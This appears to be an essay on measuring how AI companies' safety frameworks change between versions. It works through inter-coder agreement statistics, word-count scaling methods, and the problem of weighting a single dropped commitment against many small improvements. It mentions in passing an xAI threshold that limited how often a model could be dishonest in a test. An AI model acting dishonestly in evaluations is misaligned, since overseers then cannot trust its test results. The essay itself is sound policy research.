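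A post that Google DeepMind (2025) updated in April 2026 introduces "tracked capability levels", which are meant to give earlier warnings. A coder could record these as a tightening, or enter "same" after judging them equivalent to the "early warning evaluations" the company had planned since its first framework. Those evaluations were meant to use test scores to raise an alert before a model reached a main threshold. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the new levels as an improvement but notes that the company still relies on its own internal judgement.

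The Meta case is the hardest to code. Under its 2025 framework, Meta could not release a model with "high" risk, and staff had to reduce that risk to moderate. The 2026 version allows release if there is strong evidence that safeguards can withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. One coder will see a ban that became a conditional permission. Another will argue that a model whose risk had fallen to moderate was no longer "high" under the old rules either, so the only real change was the demand for better evidence. Zhu coded the change, which Meta listed openly, as a weakening with elements in both directions.

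### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders can agree often just because they both use one code most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two people code 100 revisions. The first calls 50 looser, 30 the same and 20 tighter. The second calls 60 looser, 20 the same and 20 tighter. If they had assigned those codes at random, they would have agreed on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 40%. In fact they agree on 80%, so

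κ = (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.67

The coders reached a kappa of two thirds, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Zhu used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The two additional Claude models reached 0.92 with Zhu's codes on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced the change. They reached 0.79 with each other on that second question, so they may apply the codebook in a similar way that differs from Zhu's. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't remove shared mistakes, which is a good reason to include human coders and models from several companies.

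Both measures can also be low when coders agree on nearly everything. In Zhu's blind recoding of disputed rows, the coders agreed 93% of the time on whether a change was material, but alpha was only 0.43. Almost every change was material, so chance alone would have produced very high agreement.

### Could word counts detect a moved threshold?

Political scientists often estimate a document's position from its word frequencies, without anyone reading it. Two standard methods are Wordscores, which Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry published in 2003, and Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch published in 2008.

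Wordscores starts with reference texts whose positions the researcher already knows. Suppose a cautious framework has a position of −1 and a permissive one +1. If "pause" appears eight times per 1,000 words in the first and twice in the second, there is an 80% chance that a reader who sees the word is reading the cautious text. The word's score is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. A new document's score is the average score of all its words that also appear in the reference texts.

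Wordfish needs no reference texts. It assumes that the expected number of times word *j* appears in document *i* is

exp(*α*ᵢ + *ψ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ*ω*ᵢ)

Here *α*ᵢ allows for the document's length and *ψ*ⱼ for how common the word is. *ω*ᵢ is the document's position, and *β*ⱼ describes how strongly the word's use depends on that position. The computer finds the values that best fit the word counts.

Suppose a company with a 10,000-word framework raises its threshold from AI research going "2 times" as fast to "5 times" as fast. Researchers often delete numbers before counting words, in which case neither method would detect the change. If the numbers stay in, the document's Wordscores score can move by at most 0.0002, because only one word in 10,000 has changed and word scores run from −1 to +1. If the company also adds 500 words about its safety committees with an average score of −0.2, a document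 that started at 0 falls to about −0.0095. The framework then appears more cautious even though its threshold is two and a half times as high.

Wordfish has the same problem and a second one, which is that it finds whatever dimension best explains the differences in vocabulary. That dimension may be each company's house style or the fashion for new terms such as "instrumental reasoning".

Word counts are better at finding changes that run through a whole document. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI replaced "would" with "may" at many points in its August 2025 revision, which even a simple tally would detect. Counting the numbers in threshold definitions would also be useful. Zhu found that revisions repeatedly removed these numbers, as when xAI replaced a limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a test with a general standard of acceptable risk. A coder can use such tallies to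 decide which revisions to read first.

### One clause can outweigh twenty

Even with perfect coding, a count of changes can mislead because it ignores their size. In Zhu's data, Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every 12 months instead of every six counts as one weakening, the same as Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause training until it had adequate security.

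Suppose a revision makes 20 small improvements, each of which cuts the annual chance of severe harm by 0.01 percentage points, and drops one promise, which raises that chance by 1 point. A coder would count 20 changes toward caution and one away from it, even though the risk has risen by 0.8 points. The count also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. When Zhu grouped changes by document section instead of by commitment, the share that companies had not fully announced fell from 64% to 49%.

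Researchers could write descriptions of perhaps 20 AI systems, each with specific abilities, test results and safeguards, and ask coders whether the company could train or release each one under the old text and under the new. The shift would be the set of systems for which the answer changed. Microsoft's new timetable would probably change no answers. The loss of Anthropic's promise would change the answer for any system that needed better security than the company had, except where its new conditions for delay still applied. This method would be better than giving each change a weight, because experts would have to estimate each change's effect on risk, and they disagree about much simpler estimates.

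Coders would also find systems for which the text gives no clear answer, especially where it relies on phrases such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". They should report those cases separately. If the number grows from one version to the next, the company has given itself more room to decide later, and the document doesn't show where its line now is.
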